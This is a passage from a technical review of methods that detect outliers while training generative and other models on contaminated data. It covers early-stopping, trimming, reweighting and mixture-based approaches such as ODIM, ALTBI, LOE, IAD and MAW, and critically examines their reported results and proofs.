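All these criteria work only if outliers have higher loss when samples are selected, which depends on how long the model has trained. In *ODIM*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) trained a VAE on Cardio, a set of 1,831 medical records, 9.6% of them outliers. The losses of inliers and outliers separated over the first 40 updates, but by 500 updates they overlapped so much that the loss could hardly distinguish the two groups. Kim and colleagues named this early separation the inlier-memorization effect.

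Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *GradStop* that the later decline comes from contamination. When they trained an autoencoder on the Shuttle dataset, its AUROC tended to fall as training went on. It did not fall when they removed the outliers from the training set.

The model learns inliers first, even though squared error gives a badly fitted outlier a longer gradient than an inlier. This happens because each update follows the sum of the gradients, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. Suppose a batch has 90 inliers with gradients of length 1, all pointing the same way, and 10 outliers with gradients of length 5. The inliers' gradients sum to a length of 90. If the outliers' gradients are at right angles to one another, their sum has a length of only about 16. If the outliers look alike and their gradients align, the sum is 50, and the model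 learns them much sooner.

Zhang and colleagues observed this pattern on the Cover dataset, where 0.96% of samples are outliers. Individual outliers had longer gradients on average throughout training, but inliers dominated the early updates.

Kim and colleagues also analysed a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. At random starting weights, the expected squared length of a sample's gradient grows as the fourth power of the sum of its absolute input values, so the gradient's length grows roughly as the square of that sum. If outliers make up 10% of the data and their inputs are three times as large as the inliers', each outlier's gradient is about nine times as long. The outliers' gradients then have about the same total length as the inliers', even before any cancellation.

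The choice of scaling therefore matters. Standardisation gives each variable a mean of zero, which tends to leave inliers with small values and outliers with large ones. Min-max scaling, which maps each variable to the range from 0 to 1, keeps the two groups more alike. On 30 tabular datasets, min-max scaling gave an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 76.0% for standardisation.

The effect does not always appear. Zhang and colleagues found that on the Vowels dataset, DeepSVDD, a detector that maps samples close to a common centre, got worse from the start of training while an autoencoder kept improving, so a fixed number of updates would not suit both.

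### ODIM and ALTBI

ODIM uses the losses of a deliberately undertrained model as OOD scores. The procedure is as follows:

1. Scale every variable to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Train an importance-weighted autoencoder, a VAE variant that averages over several codes per sample (here 50) to get a tighter likelihood bound.
3. After every 10 updates, fit two Gaussians to the distribution of losses and measure how far apart they are.
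4. Keep the model at which this distance is greatest, and stop after 10 checks without improvement.
5. Repeat with 10 random starting points and average each sample's losses.

Training often ends before the model has seen every sample once. On Cover, which has about 286,000 records, ODIM took 7.7 seconds, isolation forest took 6.2 seconds, and DeepSVDD took nearly an hour.

Kim and colleagues tested ODIM on the 57 datasets of ADBench. It averaged an AUROC of 75.7% on 46 tabular datasets, compared with 74.0% for a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the data. On six image datasets, represented by features from a pretrained network, ODIM averaged 81.3%, compared with 75.7% for a diffusion-based detector. These figures measure how well ODIM finds outliers already in the training set, not how well the undertrained model would flag new kinds of outlier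 after deployment.

*ALTBI* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that ODIM's stopping rule often misses the best update and sometimes selects one where the effect is absent. It also found that the effect is clearer when the data contain fewer outliers, which suggested leaving out likely outliers during training. The method first makes 10 ordinary updates with batches of 128 samples, then 80 more, enlarging the batch by 3% each time and leaving out the 8% of samples with the highest loss. A sample's final score is its average loss over the last 20 updates, so the method needs neither a stopping rule nor several models.

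The share of outliers varies less in larger batches, so a fixed trimming rate fits them more consistently. If 5% of the data are outliers, the standard deviation of their share is 1.9 percentage points in a batch of 128 and 0.6 in the last batch, which has about 1,320 samples.

Cho and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the number of outliers left after trimming stays below a fixed limit while the number of inliers grows with the batch, so the outliers' share of the loss shrinks towards zero. But the proof sets the cutoff at the average loss of the inliers, which is unknown in practice, and the method always trims 8% of the samples. On a dataset with 35% outliers, at least 29% of the remaining samples are still outliers, however well the losses separate the two groups.

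The contamination rate alone does not determine the result. *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an AUROC of 98.1% for ALTBI on a breast-cancer dataset with 35% outliers, but 49.1% on SpamBase, which has 40%. Across all 57 datasets, ALTBI averaged 75.7% and ODIM 75.1%. The trimming rate of 8% gave the best results in Cho and colleagues' own comparison on ADBench, but choosing it this way requires labels, so performance on a new dataset could be somewhat lower.

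Other researchers try to stop training at the right moment. *EntropyStop* (2024) tracks the entropy of the sample losses, which tends to move in the opposite direction to the AUROC. Zhang and colleagues compare the samples with the largest and smallest gradients, as rough proxies for outliers and inliers. A few labels can also help, as in *Memorize Early, Then Query* (2026), which combines the inlier-memorization effect with asking a person to label selected samples.

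### A theory of when the effect appears

Kim and Kim studied a simplified autoencoder with one hidden layer, a fixed decoder and a trainable encoder. They assumed that inliers form clusters, with each inlier within a distance r of its cluster's centre and the two closest centres a distance δ apart. An outlier is a displaced cluster member, and outliers make up at most a fraction ρ of each cluster.

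The argument is roughly that, early in training, the network learns what the members of a cluster have in common, so its output for every member moves towards the centre. Inliers are already near the centre, so their reconstruction errors are small. A displaced outlier also gets an output near the centre, so its error is about as large as its displacement. As training continues, the network starts to fit individual samples, and the difference between the errors of inliers and outliers shrinks.

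The theorem states that there is an interval of training steps in which every inlier has a lower error than any outlier displaced by more than δ + 2r. The factors that matter are:

- **Onset:** the guaranteed interval can begin sooner when the smallest cluster is larger.
- **Duration:** the interval lasts longer when clusters are compact, far apart and similar in size, outliers are few, and the initial weights already reconstruct the cluster centres fairly well.
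- **Strength:** the theorem covers smaller displacements when the clusters are compact and close together.

Distance between clusters therefore has opposite effects on duration and strength, while compactness helps with both.

The proof's conditions appear to exclude the outliers the theorem is about. Let s be the proof's limit on outlier displacements, and let L be its bound on how much the network can stretch a distance. The conditions require δ > 2L(r + s) + 4(r + ρs). In the proof, an idealised version of the network also reconstructs every centre to within 2(r + ρs), so its outputs for the two closest centres must be at least δ − 4(r + ρs) apart. By the required inequality, this is more than 2L(r + s). But the outputs can be at most Lδ apart, so s must be smaller than δ/2, and no outlier can be displaced by more than δ + 2r. The intuition may still be right, but it needs evidence from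 experiments.

Kim and Kim simulated 2,000 points in three clusters and trained both the encoder and the decoder. They measured the longest run of epochs (passes through the training data) in which the AUROC stayed at or above 90%.

| Factor | Change | Epochs at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within clusters | 1.0 to 4.0 | 372 to 193 |
| Largest cluster relative to smallest | 1:1 to 27:1 | 596 to 462 |
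| Outlier rate | 3% to 25% | 391 to 94 |
| Initial reconstruction error | 0.40 to 0.60 | 472 to 362 |

Every change goes in the predicted direction, but the results are inconsistent between experiments. The balanced clusters in the second row had a spread of 1.5 and lasted 596 epochs, while the tighter clusters in the first row lasted only 372. Another factor, perhaps the position of the clusters, seems to matter as much as most of those in the table. The outlier rate has the clearest effect.

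### Compact features and averaged starting weights

Kim and Kim derive two guidelines. The first is to replace raw inputs with features from a pretrained network, which should make the inlier clusters more compact. They use a vision transformer (ViT) for images and TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, for some of the tabular datasets. The second is to keep a running average of the network's weights over the first 50 updates and start the main training from that average, to reduce the irregular influence of outliers early in training.

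Pretrained features made a large difference on some images. With one CIFAR-10 category as inliers, ALTBI's average AUROC was 57.6% on raw pixels, with or without averaging the weights, and 88.8% with both averaging and features from a pretrained ViT. On SVHN, the same two changes lowered it from 59.2% to 58.1%. The ViT probably helps because it has already learned to recognise objects from other images. That knowledge comes from outside the contaminated training set, so the gain does not come from the inlier-memorization effect alone.

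Across all of ADBench, the changes raised ALTBI's average AUROC from 75.7% to 76.6% and ODIM's from 75.1% to 75.7%. The original ALTBI already used pretrained features for the images and text in ADBench. Averaging the weights contributed about half a point in each case. Each update keeps 99.9% of the old average, so if the average starts from the random initial weights, these still make up 95% of it after 50 updates. The main training therefore starts from weights very close to an ordinary random initialisation.

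Pretrained features can also make detection worse. When Kim and Kim switched ODIM to TabPFN features on Shuttle, its AUROC fell from 98.1% to 70.9%. Without labels, a user would have no direct way to notice such a drop.

### What early stopping costs in sample quality

The main evaluations of ODIM and ALTBI measure detection, not the quality of generated samples, which probably suffers because the methods stop training early. ALTBI draws about 42,000 samples during training, less than one pass through the 60,000 training images of MNIST. If the theory is right, the network at this stage has learned what inliers have in common but little of what distinguishes them. A VAE stopped there would tend to generate blurred averages, and its FID would be poor.

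This also matters for detectors that have to locate an anomaly. An undertrained model of brain scans would blur the folds of a healthy brain, producing reconstruction errors all over the image. A small lesion could be hard to see among them, even if the scan's total error was still unusually high.

One way around this is to use the early losses only to clean the training set, then train a second model on what remains for as long as necessary. Suppose 5% of 10,000 samples are outliers, and discarding the 1,000 samples with the highest early loss removes 80% of them. The remaining 9,000 samples include 100 outliers, or 1.1%. The filter also removes 600 inliers, mostly unusual ones, so the second model would generate similar samples less often and be more likely to flag them as outliers.

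Even 1% contamination can do considerable damage. In the digit experiment in *Beyond Clean Training Data*, it lowered the de-biased score's AUROC by more than half as much as 5% did. If training on the filtered data gave the same result as training with 1% contamination, filtering would recover a little under half of the AUROC lost at 5%. The recovery might be smaller, because the outliers left after filtering are the ones the first model fit best.

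## Inferring which samples are outliers while training

A filter based on early losses selects the samples to drop only once, so its mistakes affect the final model. Other methods revise the selection throughout training. They score the training samples with the current model, use the scores to guess which ones are outliers, train further based on that guess, and then score the samples again. Trimming also works this way, but the model learns nothing from the samples it leaves out.

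### Learning from presumed outliers

In Outlier Exposure, labelled outliers teach the model where not to expect normal data. Qiu, Li and colleagues adapted the idea to unlabelled outliers in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*. Their method, LOE, uses two losses that share the network weights θ. Minimising Lₙ makes a sample look more normal to the model, and minimising Lₐ has the opposite effect. Each training sample also has a label yᵢ, which is 0 for a presumed inlier and 1 for a presumed outlier. The joint loss is

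L(θ, y) = Σᵢ [(1 − yᵢ) Lₙ(xᵢ) + yᵢ Lₐ(xᵢ)]

The user supplies an assumed contamination rate, ε̂, and exactly ε̂N of the N samples must be labeled 1. Changing a sample's label from 0 to 1 changes the joint loss by Lₐ − Lₙ, so the loss is lowest when the ε̂N samples with the highest Lₙ − Lₐ are labeled 1.

After one or two ordinary passes through the data, the algorithm ranks the samples in each batch, labels the top fraction ε̂ as outliers, and takes one gradient step with the labels fixed. A "soft" version labels presumed outliers 0.5 instead of 1, so both losses apply to them at half weight. At test time the OOD score is Lₙ alone, because future outliers may differ from those in the training set.

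For DeepSVDD, Lₙ is the squared distance from f(x) to the common centre c, ‖f(x) − c‖², and Lₐ is its inverse, 1/‖f(x) − c‖². Minimising Lₐ pushes presumed outliers away from the centre, but more weakly the farther away they are.

None of the LOE results concern generative models. The main image experiments used one network that recognises rotations and shifts of an image and another, NTL, that learns its own transformations of the data. Using LOE with a VAE would require choosing an opposite loss. Reversing the sign of the usual loss is risky because the result may have no lower bound, and Qiu and colleagues' convergence argument requires one.

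The results show that training on presumed outliers can work better than trimming them. With one CIFAR-10 category as inliers and 10% contamination, NTL had an AUROC of 91.3% after ordinary training, 93.5% with trimming and 94.9% with LOE. Training on clean data gave 95.7%, so LOE recovered about four-fifths of the loss and trimming recovered half. Both methods were given the true contamination rate. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, assuming a rate that was wrong by five percentage points lowered the AUROC of LOE's hard version by at most 1.4 points.

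On some tabular datasets, LOE did better with contaminated data than the same detector did with clean data. On the Speech dataset, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged samples that are outliers with the share of outliers flagged, rose from 9.5% to 50.8%. But the contaminating samples were outliers from the test set with noise added. Although the noise was large to limit leakage, the model still trained on altered copies of the outliers it later had to detect. These results therefore give no reason to expect such a gain on new kinds of outliers.

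### Weights centred on the median

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, avoid the need for an assumed rate. Their method, IAD, trains a model with equal weights, scores every training sample, and gives sample i, with score sᵢ, the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(a(sᵢ − m)))

for the next round. Here m is the median score, and a is 4 divided by the distance from the median to the lowest or the highest score, whichever is closer. The weights multiply the samples' losses. After each round, IAD counts how many samples have moved from one half of the ranking to the other. It runs for 10 or 15 rounds and keeps the model from the round with the fewest such moves.

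IAD works with any model that produces a loss and a score. With a normalizing flow, which is a generative model, IAD raised the AUROC on the Cardio medical records from 86.9% to 90.3%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 5% to 20% contamination, the flow's AUROC changed by at most 0.9 points in either direction. An ordinary autoencoder's AUROC rose from 88.6% to 99.9% on one dataset of satellite measurements but fell from 70.7% to 68.7% on Cardio.

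*Anomaly detection under contaminated data* applies a similar approach to sensor records. It reweights an autoencoder's training samples by reconstruction error and reports that this tracks machine wear better than ordinary training does.

IAD always gives a sample at the median a weight of 0.5, whether the training set contains 1% outliers or 40%. In *Beyond Clean Training Data*, Li, Kang and Kim object that this amounts to assuming that half the samples are outliers. The objection is a little too strong, because halving every weight would hardly affect training. The problem is that the weights differ so much among inliers that the model neglects the less typical ones.

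### Estimating the share of outliers

Li, Kang and Kim's own method estimates the contamination rate during training and uses the estimate to set the weights:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every sample.
2. Compute each training sample's OOD score ŝ and rescale it to s = min(max((ŝ − T_low)/(T_high − T_low), 0), 1). Scores below the lower threshold T_low become 0 and those above T_high become 1.
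3. Update ε̂, the estimated share of outliers.
4. Draw a smooth curve that falls from a weight of about 1 for low scores to about 0 for high ones, with its midpoint set by the estimated share of inliers, 1 − ε̂.
5. Use weights between the uniform ones and this curve, moving closer to the curve as training goes on.
6. Stop when ε̂ settles.

The curve is smooth because scores are least reliable near the boundary between presumed inliers and outliers. The transition is gradual because strong weights are less necessary early in training, due to the inlier-memorization effect, and the scores are not yet good enough to justify them.

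The table compares the three schemes on the ten-image batch from the discussion of trimming. LOE is given the correct contamination rate, 20%, and uses an opposite loss that falls as the normal loss rises. The last column stands in for Li, Kang and Kim's final weights. Its values come from rescaling the losses to run from 0 to 1, then applying a logistic curve with a slope of 12 and a midpoint of 0.8.

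| Image | Loss | LOE label | IAD weight | Weight centred on the inlier share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple outlier | 60 | inlier | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Best-fitted inlier | 90 | inlier | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Six other inliers | 93–107 | inlier | 0.33–0.67 | 1.00 |
| Worst-fitted inlier | 110 | outlier | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Complex outlier | 300 | outlier | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The curve centred on the inlier share gives the inliers almost equal weight, whereas IAD gives the best-fitted inlier nearly three times the weight of the worst-fitted one. Trimming drops the worst-fitted inlier, and LOE also trains the model to reject it. All three schemes treat the simple outlier as normal, and IAD gives it the largest weight in the batch.

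The thresholds in step 2 can greatly change an outlier's weight. Suppose the batch also contained an outlier with a loss of 150 nats. If T_high stayed at 300, this outlier would have a rescaled score of 0.375 and a weight of 0.99, because its loss is low relative to the extreme image's 300. Lowering T_high to 160 would reduce its weight to 0.23 and still leave the worst-fitted inlier with a weight of 0.97.

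### Negative weights for suspected outliers

Some detectors learn what to reject from artificial "negative" samples, made by altering inliers. Li, Kang and Kim replace these with the suspected outliers already in the training set. Their weights range from 1 for presumed inliers to −1 for presumed outliers, again starting uniform and changing gradually.

A weight of −1 reverses a sample's gradient, so each update raises its loss. Li, Kang and Kim applied this to three detectors, CSI, CnC and VOS, in each case using a VAE trained on the ELBO. These experiments therefore concern generative models, unlike those with LOE. Training lowers the ELBO of suspected outliers, so the model should give them higher OOD scores.

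Negative weights, unlike weights between 0 and 1, could cause a few suspected outliers to dominate the updates, much as badly fitted samples do under squared error. The KL term of the ELBO has no upper limit, so the encoder can keep raising an outlier's loss by moving its code further from the prior. Keeping the weights close to uniform early in training delays this problem but does not rule it out.

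### How much detection improves

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for a VAE with the de-biased likelihood as its OOD score and weights between 0 and 1.

| Inliers and outliers | Contamination rate | Ordinary training | IAD | Li, Kang and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, EMNIST letters | 1% | 78.1 | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| | 2% | 75.7 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| | 5% | 59.2 | 76.5 | 82.4 |
| | 10% | 52.1 | 65.9 | 69.8 |
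| CIFAR-10 photographs, CelebA faces | 1% | 58.6 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| | 2% | 56.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 |

With clean training data, the AUROC on digits is 100%. The method recovers 61% of the AUROC lost at 1% contamination but only 37% at 10%. A model trained with the method at 10% contamination also does worse than one trained without it at 2%. At 10% contamination, removing four-fifths of the letters by other means would therefore help more than using this method.

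On CIFAR-10 the method gains only 3.6 points, but little could be recovered because the clean baseline is 63%. The method repairs damage from contamination but does not fix the ordinary weakness of VAE likelihoods on varied photographs.

The gains are larger than chance variation between training runs. Over ten runs on digits at 1% contamination, the standard error was 0.21 points for the new method and 0.55 for IAD. The new method also did not visibly worsen detection when the training data were clean. With ImageNet-1k as inliers and OpenImage-O photographs as outliers, the de-biased score stayed at 55.2%, while IAD lowered it to 53.4%.

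With negative weights, the VOS version improved from 84.8% to 96.0% on digits at 1% contamination and from 60.5% to 79.9% at 10%. The gain at 10% is slightly larger than with weights between 0 and 1. However, the model was trained to reject letters, the same kind of outlier it was tested on, so the extra gain may not extend to other kinds.

Li, Kang and Kim also compared their method with co-teaching, which was designed for wrong labels and trains two networks side by side, each selecting low-loss samples for the other to learn from. With the de-biased VAE, on four larger pairs of datasets at 1% contamination, their method was better by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The smallest of these differences could easily be chance. Co-teaching needs about twice the memory, which may be a better reason to avoid it.

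In the supplement, G-ODIN, a classifier-based detector, has exactly the same results for digits and letters at 1% contamination as at 2%, with and without protection. Every other detector in the comparison does worse at 2% than at 1%, so one of the two G-ODIN rows is probably a copying error.

### How good is the estimated share?

*FlexUOD* (Liu, Zhou et al.) argues that existing outlier detectors perform unevenly because they cannot determine how many outliers a dataset contains, and its method also estimates this number. *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) warns that assuming the wrong outlier rate can severely degrade detection, especially when inliers and outliers overlap. The losses in the LOE test may therefore have been small because inliers and outliers were easy to separate in that dataset.

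Li, Kang and Kim report very accurate estimates of the contamination rate. For the de-biased VAE on digits, the normalised error was 0.001 at 1% contamination, 0.003 at 2% and 0.013 at 5%. IAD makes no estimate, but they list its errors as 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90, which are the values one gets by guessing 50% and dividing the error by 0.5. If the same scaling applies to the VAE, its estimates were wrong by about 0.05, 0.15 and 0.65 percentage points. Switching to the final weights without a gradual transition tripled the error at 1%, though it remained small.

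The estimates for CIFAR-10 are harder to explain. At 1% contamination with faces, the reported error is again about 0.05 percentage points, yet the protected detector's AUROC on test images was only 62.2%. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, that AUROC means faces score only 0.44 standard deviations higher than photographs on average. Even if both distributions were known exactly, the best possible estimate of the share of faces from 45,000 scores would have a standard error of about one percentage point, 20 times the reported error.

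The training scores may have separated the two groups much better than the test scores did, or their distributions may have had a more favourable shape. The procedure's settings may also have happened to suit low contamination rates. All the reported estimates are for rates of 5% or less, so results for 0%, 10% and 30% with the same settings would help. Until then, a user should treat the estimate as a rough guide and check it by inspecting a random sample of the training data.

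### A contamination probability for each sample

The weights in IAD and in Li, Kang and Kim's method are not probabilities. A weight of 0.3 does not mean that a sample has a 30% chance of being an inlier. Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, derive a loss that does return a probability. It applies to supervised learning, where the model predicts an output y from an input x and some of the recorded outputs are corrupt:

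loss = −log[(1 − π(x)) p(y|x) + π(x) q(y|x)]

The network learns three things together. p(y|x) is the usual prediction, q(y|x) is the distribution of corrupt outputs, and π(x) is the probability that an output for this input is corrupt, before one has looked at it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of corruption once the output is known:

r = π(x) q(y|x) / [(1 − π(x)) p(y|x) + π(x) q(y|x)]

The loss scales each sample's gradient through the clean prediction by 1 − r. The method therefore guesses which samples are outliers and retrains in the same step, without a fixed rate or a separate weight curve.

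Leeney and colleagues point to a built-in penalty against labelling every sample corrupt when a model has a second distribution, q, for awkward samples. The probabilities in q must add up to 1, so the more kinds of output q covers, the less probability it can give to each. A sample counts as corrupt only when its probability under q exceeds its probability under p by enough to make up for π.

In a simulated regression with 25% corrupt outputs, r classified 96.7% of samples correctly. The researchers then changed labels in CIFAR-10 to similar categories, such as cat to dog, and trained on features from a pretrained network. With 40% of the labels in the affected categories changed, accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 78.4% for ordinary training and 80.2% for the best of three other robust losses. When they replaced 20% of labels at random instead, the method did slightly worse than ordinary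 training. When they changed 60% of the labels in the affected categories to similar ones, wrong labels outnumbered right ones in those categories, and r missed some of the corrupted samples.

These tests involve wrong labels, not out-of-distribution inputs. In an unsupervised version, p(x) and q(x) would both be distributions over images, and the loss would be the negative log-likelihood of a mixture. Only the assumptions the user builds into π and q would determine which component should hold the inliers.

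The penalty that prevents over-flagging also becomes very large for images. If q is uniform over all binary images of 784 pixels, each image has a loss of 543 nats under q. An outlier with a loss of 300 nats under the main model and a prior contamination probability of 10% would then have a posterior contamination probability of about 10^−107. If q had learned to model such outliers with a loss of 100 nats, the posterior would be practically 1. So q has to be a good generative model of the outliers, and when the losses differ by hundreds of nats, r will seldom be far from 0 or 1.

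### When a wrong guess reinforces itself

Every method in this section trains on its own guesses about which samples are outliers, so an early mistake can persist. Suppose 80% of the scans in a training set show common healthy anatomy, 10% a rare but healthy variant, and 10% lesions. After a short period of ordinary training, the average losses are 100 nats for the common anatomy, 180 for the rare variant and 170 for the lesions. A method that correctly assumes 10% contamination flags the rare variant. It then keeps training on the lesions, whose loss falls to perhaps 110, while the rare variant stays at 180. The next round flags the same scans again, by a wider margin.

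The estimated share of outliers in this example is exactly right, but every scan the method flags is healthy. An accurate ε̂ therefore isn't evidence that a method has found the outliers.

Kim, Yu and colleagues rely on a feedback loop in which samples with low weights get less training, so their scores rise and their weights fall further. They call this a "self-enforcing effect". On a dataset of heart-rhythm records, it pushed most weights towards 0 or 1 and separated true inliers from true outliers well. The effect would strengthen a wrong separation just as readily. With the autoencoder, results sometimes peaked in an early round and then got worse.

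Their rule for choosing a round offers only partial protection. On average it captured 58.7% of the improvement available from the best round, compared with 50.1% for using the last round. It selects for a stable ranking, but in the brain scan example the wrong ranking is stable. Li, Kang and Kim's rule has the same weakness, because ε̂ can settle at 10% while the method rejects the wrong 10%. Their main safeguard is the slow transition, which gives the model time to learn the rare variant before the weights start to count against it.

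LOE also begins with ordinary training, and it assigns new labels in every batch, so a wrong label can be corrected later. Hard labels make this difficult because training pushes a mislabelled inlier away. With DeepSVDD, the hard loss for such a sample is 1/u, where u is its squared distance from the centre, and minimising it pushes the sample outwards indefinitely. Soft labels give the loss ½(u + 1/u), which is lowest at u = 1, so minimising it pulls a distant mislabelled inlier back to that distance.

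Hard and soft labels gave very different results on surveillance video of a footpath. At 20% contamination, the AUROC was 76.0% with ordinary training, 59.6% with hard labels and 79.2% with soft labels. Using hard labels was therefore much worse than ignoring the contamination. The two versions had been equally good on CIFAR-10, so success on one dataset is a poor guide to which version is safe on another.

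Co-teaching addresses the problem by training two networks and having each choose the other's training samples, assuming that the two make different mistakes. Kim, Yu and colleagues tried a related idea, averaging the scores of five autoencoders, each trained on 80% of the data. This made IAD's results less variable but rarely much better.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* argues for removing outliers before training the detector, so that any standard detector can use the cleaned data. This prevents the detector from reinforcing its own guesses about which scans are outliers, but the training set still lacks any scans that the cleaning step wrongly removes.

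A simple way to find unstable guesses is to repeat the training from different random starting weights and check the samples flagged as outliers in only some runs. This does not expose mistakes that every run makes, such as failing to flag images of house numbers mixed into CIFAR-10 photographs.

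## Giving outliers their own part of the model

A training method can let the model learn suspected outliers in a separate part, which the user removes before generating samples or scoring new inputs. This is an alternative to ignoring the outliers or pushing the model away from them.

If a model fits the earlier mixture of inliers around 0 and outliers around 10 with two Gaussians, deleting the Gaussian at 10 leaves an exact model of the inliers. But the mixture alone does not identify which Gaussian models the inliers. Each design therefore assumes some structural difference between inliers and outliers, and can fail when the data lack it.

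### Two codebooks

Robust VQ-VAE, which Lai and colleagues designed after seeing an ordinary VQ-VAE generate mostly masked faces, assumes that outliers are harder to reconstruct than inliers. It has one codebook of 512 entries for inliers and another of 256 for outliers, with a shared encoder and decoder. Training works as follows:

1. In the first epoch, every image uses the inlier codebook.
2. In each later epoch, the algorithm ranks the images in a batch by their reconstruction error from the previous epoch. The worst 20% use the outlier codebook and the rest use the inlier codebook.
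3. Each update changes the encoder, the decoder and both codebooks. The loss uses distances instead of squared distances, which limits the pull of badly fitted images.
4. After training, the algorithm drops the outlier codebook and encodes all the training images with the inlier codebook. The network that generates new combinations learns from these codes only.

The model also changes how it matches the encoder's output z to a codebook entry e. It picks the entry with the smallest weighted distance

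d(z, e) = √(Σᵢ sᵢ²(zᵢ − eᵢ)²)

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the codebook's entries in coordinate i. Suppose s = (2, 0.5) and z = (0, 0). The entry (1, 0) is at a weighted distance of 2 and the entry (0, 3) at 1.5, so the model picks (0, 3), although (1, 0) is closer by ordinary distance. Lai and colleagues argue that a coordinate in which all entries are nearly the same says little about which one fits best, so it should count for less. When they used ordinary distance, the codebook entries kept growing and training diverged.

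The table gives the percentage of generated images that were inliers. The bedroom outliers have black rectangles pasted over them.

| Outliers in the training set | Faces, robust VQ-VAE | Bedrooms, robust VQ-VAE | Bedrooms, VQ-VAE | Bedrooms, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.4 | 97.6 | 66.7 | 92.8 |
| 10% | 96.6 | 95.7 | 53.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 93.2 | 86.6 | 25.9 | 82.0 |
| 30% | 91.8 | 77.4 | 16.3 | 70.2 |

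The second codebook corrects the VQ-VAE's tendency to amplify outliers, but it does less well on bedrooms at 30% contamination, where 22.6% of the generated images are still outliers. One reason may be that the method always sends 20% of the images to the outlier codebook, so at least a third of the outliers must use the inlier codebook. Another may be that a black rectangle is easier to reconstruct than the furniture it hides. At 5% contamination, the fixed share means that at least three-quarters of the images that use the outlier codebook are inliers.

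The robust model's FID on faces stayed between 42 and 45 at every contamination rate, while the ordinary VQ-VAE's rose from 43 to 242. But an ordinary GAN had a better FID than the robust model at every rate up to 25%, scoring 5.7 on clean data and 40.6 at 25%, even though it generated more masked faces. On bedrooms, the GAN had the better FID at every rate. Lai and colleagues compared the robust model with a plain VAE only by eye, and the VAE's faces were blurrier.

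They did not test detection. One could try to detect outliers by encoding a new image with the inlier codebook alone and measuring the reconstruction error. But the decoder has also learned to generate outliers, so this may not work well even if the model produces good samples.

This design would fail if the brain scans were contaminated with blank images. The model would soon reconstruct the blank images with very little error, so they would stay in the inlier codebook, while the most intricate healthy scans would move to the outlier codebook.

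### A narrow part for inliers and a wide part for outliers

Lai, Zou and Lerman (2023), in *Robust Variational Autoencoding with Wasserstein Penalty for Novelty Detection*, assume instead that inliers vary in fewer ways than outliers. Their model, MAW, first appeared in their 2020 preprint. Where an ordinary VAE encodes an image as one Gaussian, MAW encodes it as a mixture of two:

q(z|x) = ηN(μ₁, Σ₁) + (1 − η)N(μ₂, Σ₂)

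The first Gaussian is the inlier part, and its weight η is 5/6 by default. Its covariance Σ₁ has half the rank of Σ₂, the covariance of the outlier part, where rank is the number of independent directions in which a distribution spreads. The latent space has two dimensions, so the inlier part should spread along a line and the outlier part over the whole plane.

A dimension-reduction step produces these Gaussians. For each part j, the encoder outputs a list mⱼ of 128 means and a list sⱼ of 128 spreads. A learned matrix A, with 128 rows and two columns, compresses them:

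μⱼ = Aᵀmⱼ,  Mⱼ = Aᵀ diag(sⱼ) A,  Σⱼ = MⱼMⱼᵀ

For the inlier part, the model sets the smaller eigenvalue of M₁ to zero before computing Σ₁. The Gaussians can tilt in any direction, whereas an ordinary VAE treats the latent coordinates as independent. The software requires both covariances to have full rank, so MAW adds the identity matrix to each. The inlier part therefore has a variance of at least 1 in every direction, which reduces the contrast between line and plane.

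To score a test image, MAW draws five codes from the inlier part only, decodes them and compares the results with the image. Low similarity indicates an outlier. The weight η is the same for every image, so MAW does not estimate how likely a particular training image is to be an outlier.

### Why a Wasserstein penalty

MAW also replaces the KL term with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. MAW estimates this distance with an extra network trained to distinguish the encoder's codes from samples of the prior, as some GANs do for images.

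The argument for the change resembles the argument for using a median instead of a mean. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the Wasserstein distance equals the distance between their centres, while the KL divergence grows with its square. In the earlier example, with five-sixths of the weight on the inliers and the two parts six units apart, the KL penalty put the inlier part one unit from the prior's centre. If the inlier part lies a units from the centre, on the line between the two parts, the average Wasserstein penalty is

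(5/6)a + (1/6)(6 − a) = 1 + (2/3)a

which is lowest at a = 0, so the inlier part sits exactly on the prior. Lai and colleagues prove the general result for any η above one half. They also show that the KL divergence from a Gaussian of reduced rank to the prior is infinite, which makes it unsuitable for a truly flat inlier part.

This proof covers a simplified problem that penalises the two parts separately. In training, MAW compares all the codes together with the prior, and that penalty is zero when the whole mixture, outliers included, matches the prior. In the simplified theory, the outlier part, rather than the inlier part, matches the prior if η is below one half. Yet values of η from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to detection in the paper's sensitivity test, which is another reason for doubt. The 2023 paper attributes the distinction between the parts mainly to the limit on rank.

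The preprint's experiments cover contamination rates from 9% to 33%, using training sets with 100 to 6,000 inliers. MAW had the highest AUROC on network connections, chest X-rays and photographs of objects. On news articles, an energy-based model did slightly better and a one-class support vector machine did about as well. MAW's AUROC fell as contamination rose. No experiment used clean training data, so part of MAW's lead may reflect a better detector in general rather than greater resistance to contamination.

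In ablations on the network and X-ray data, Lai and colleagues replaced one component at a time, at contamination rates from 9% to 23%. AUROC fell when they used squared error, a KL-type penalty, equal ranks, a single Gaussian or independent latent coordinates. An ordinary VAE also did worse than the full model. They built the KL version by replacing the Wasserstein network with a standard GAN discriminator, so this test compares two ways of training the encoder and does not isolate the effect of the KL formula.

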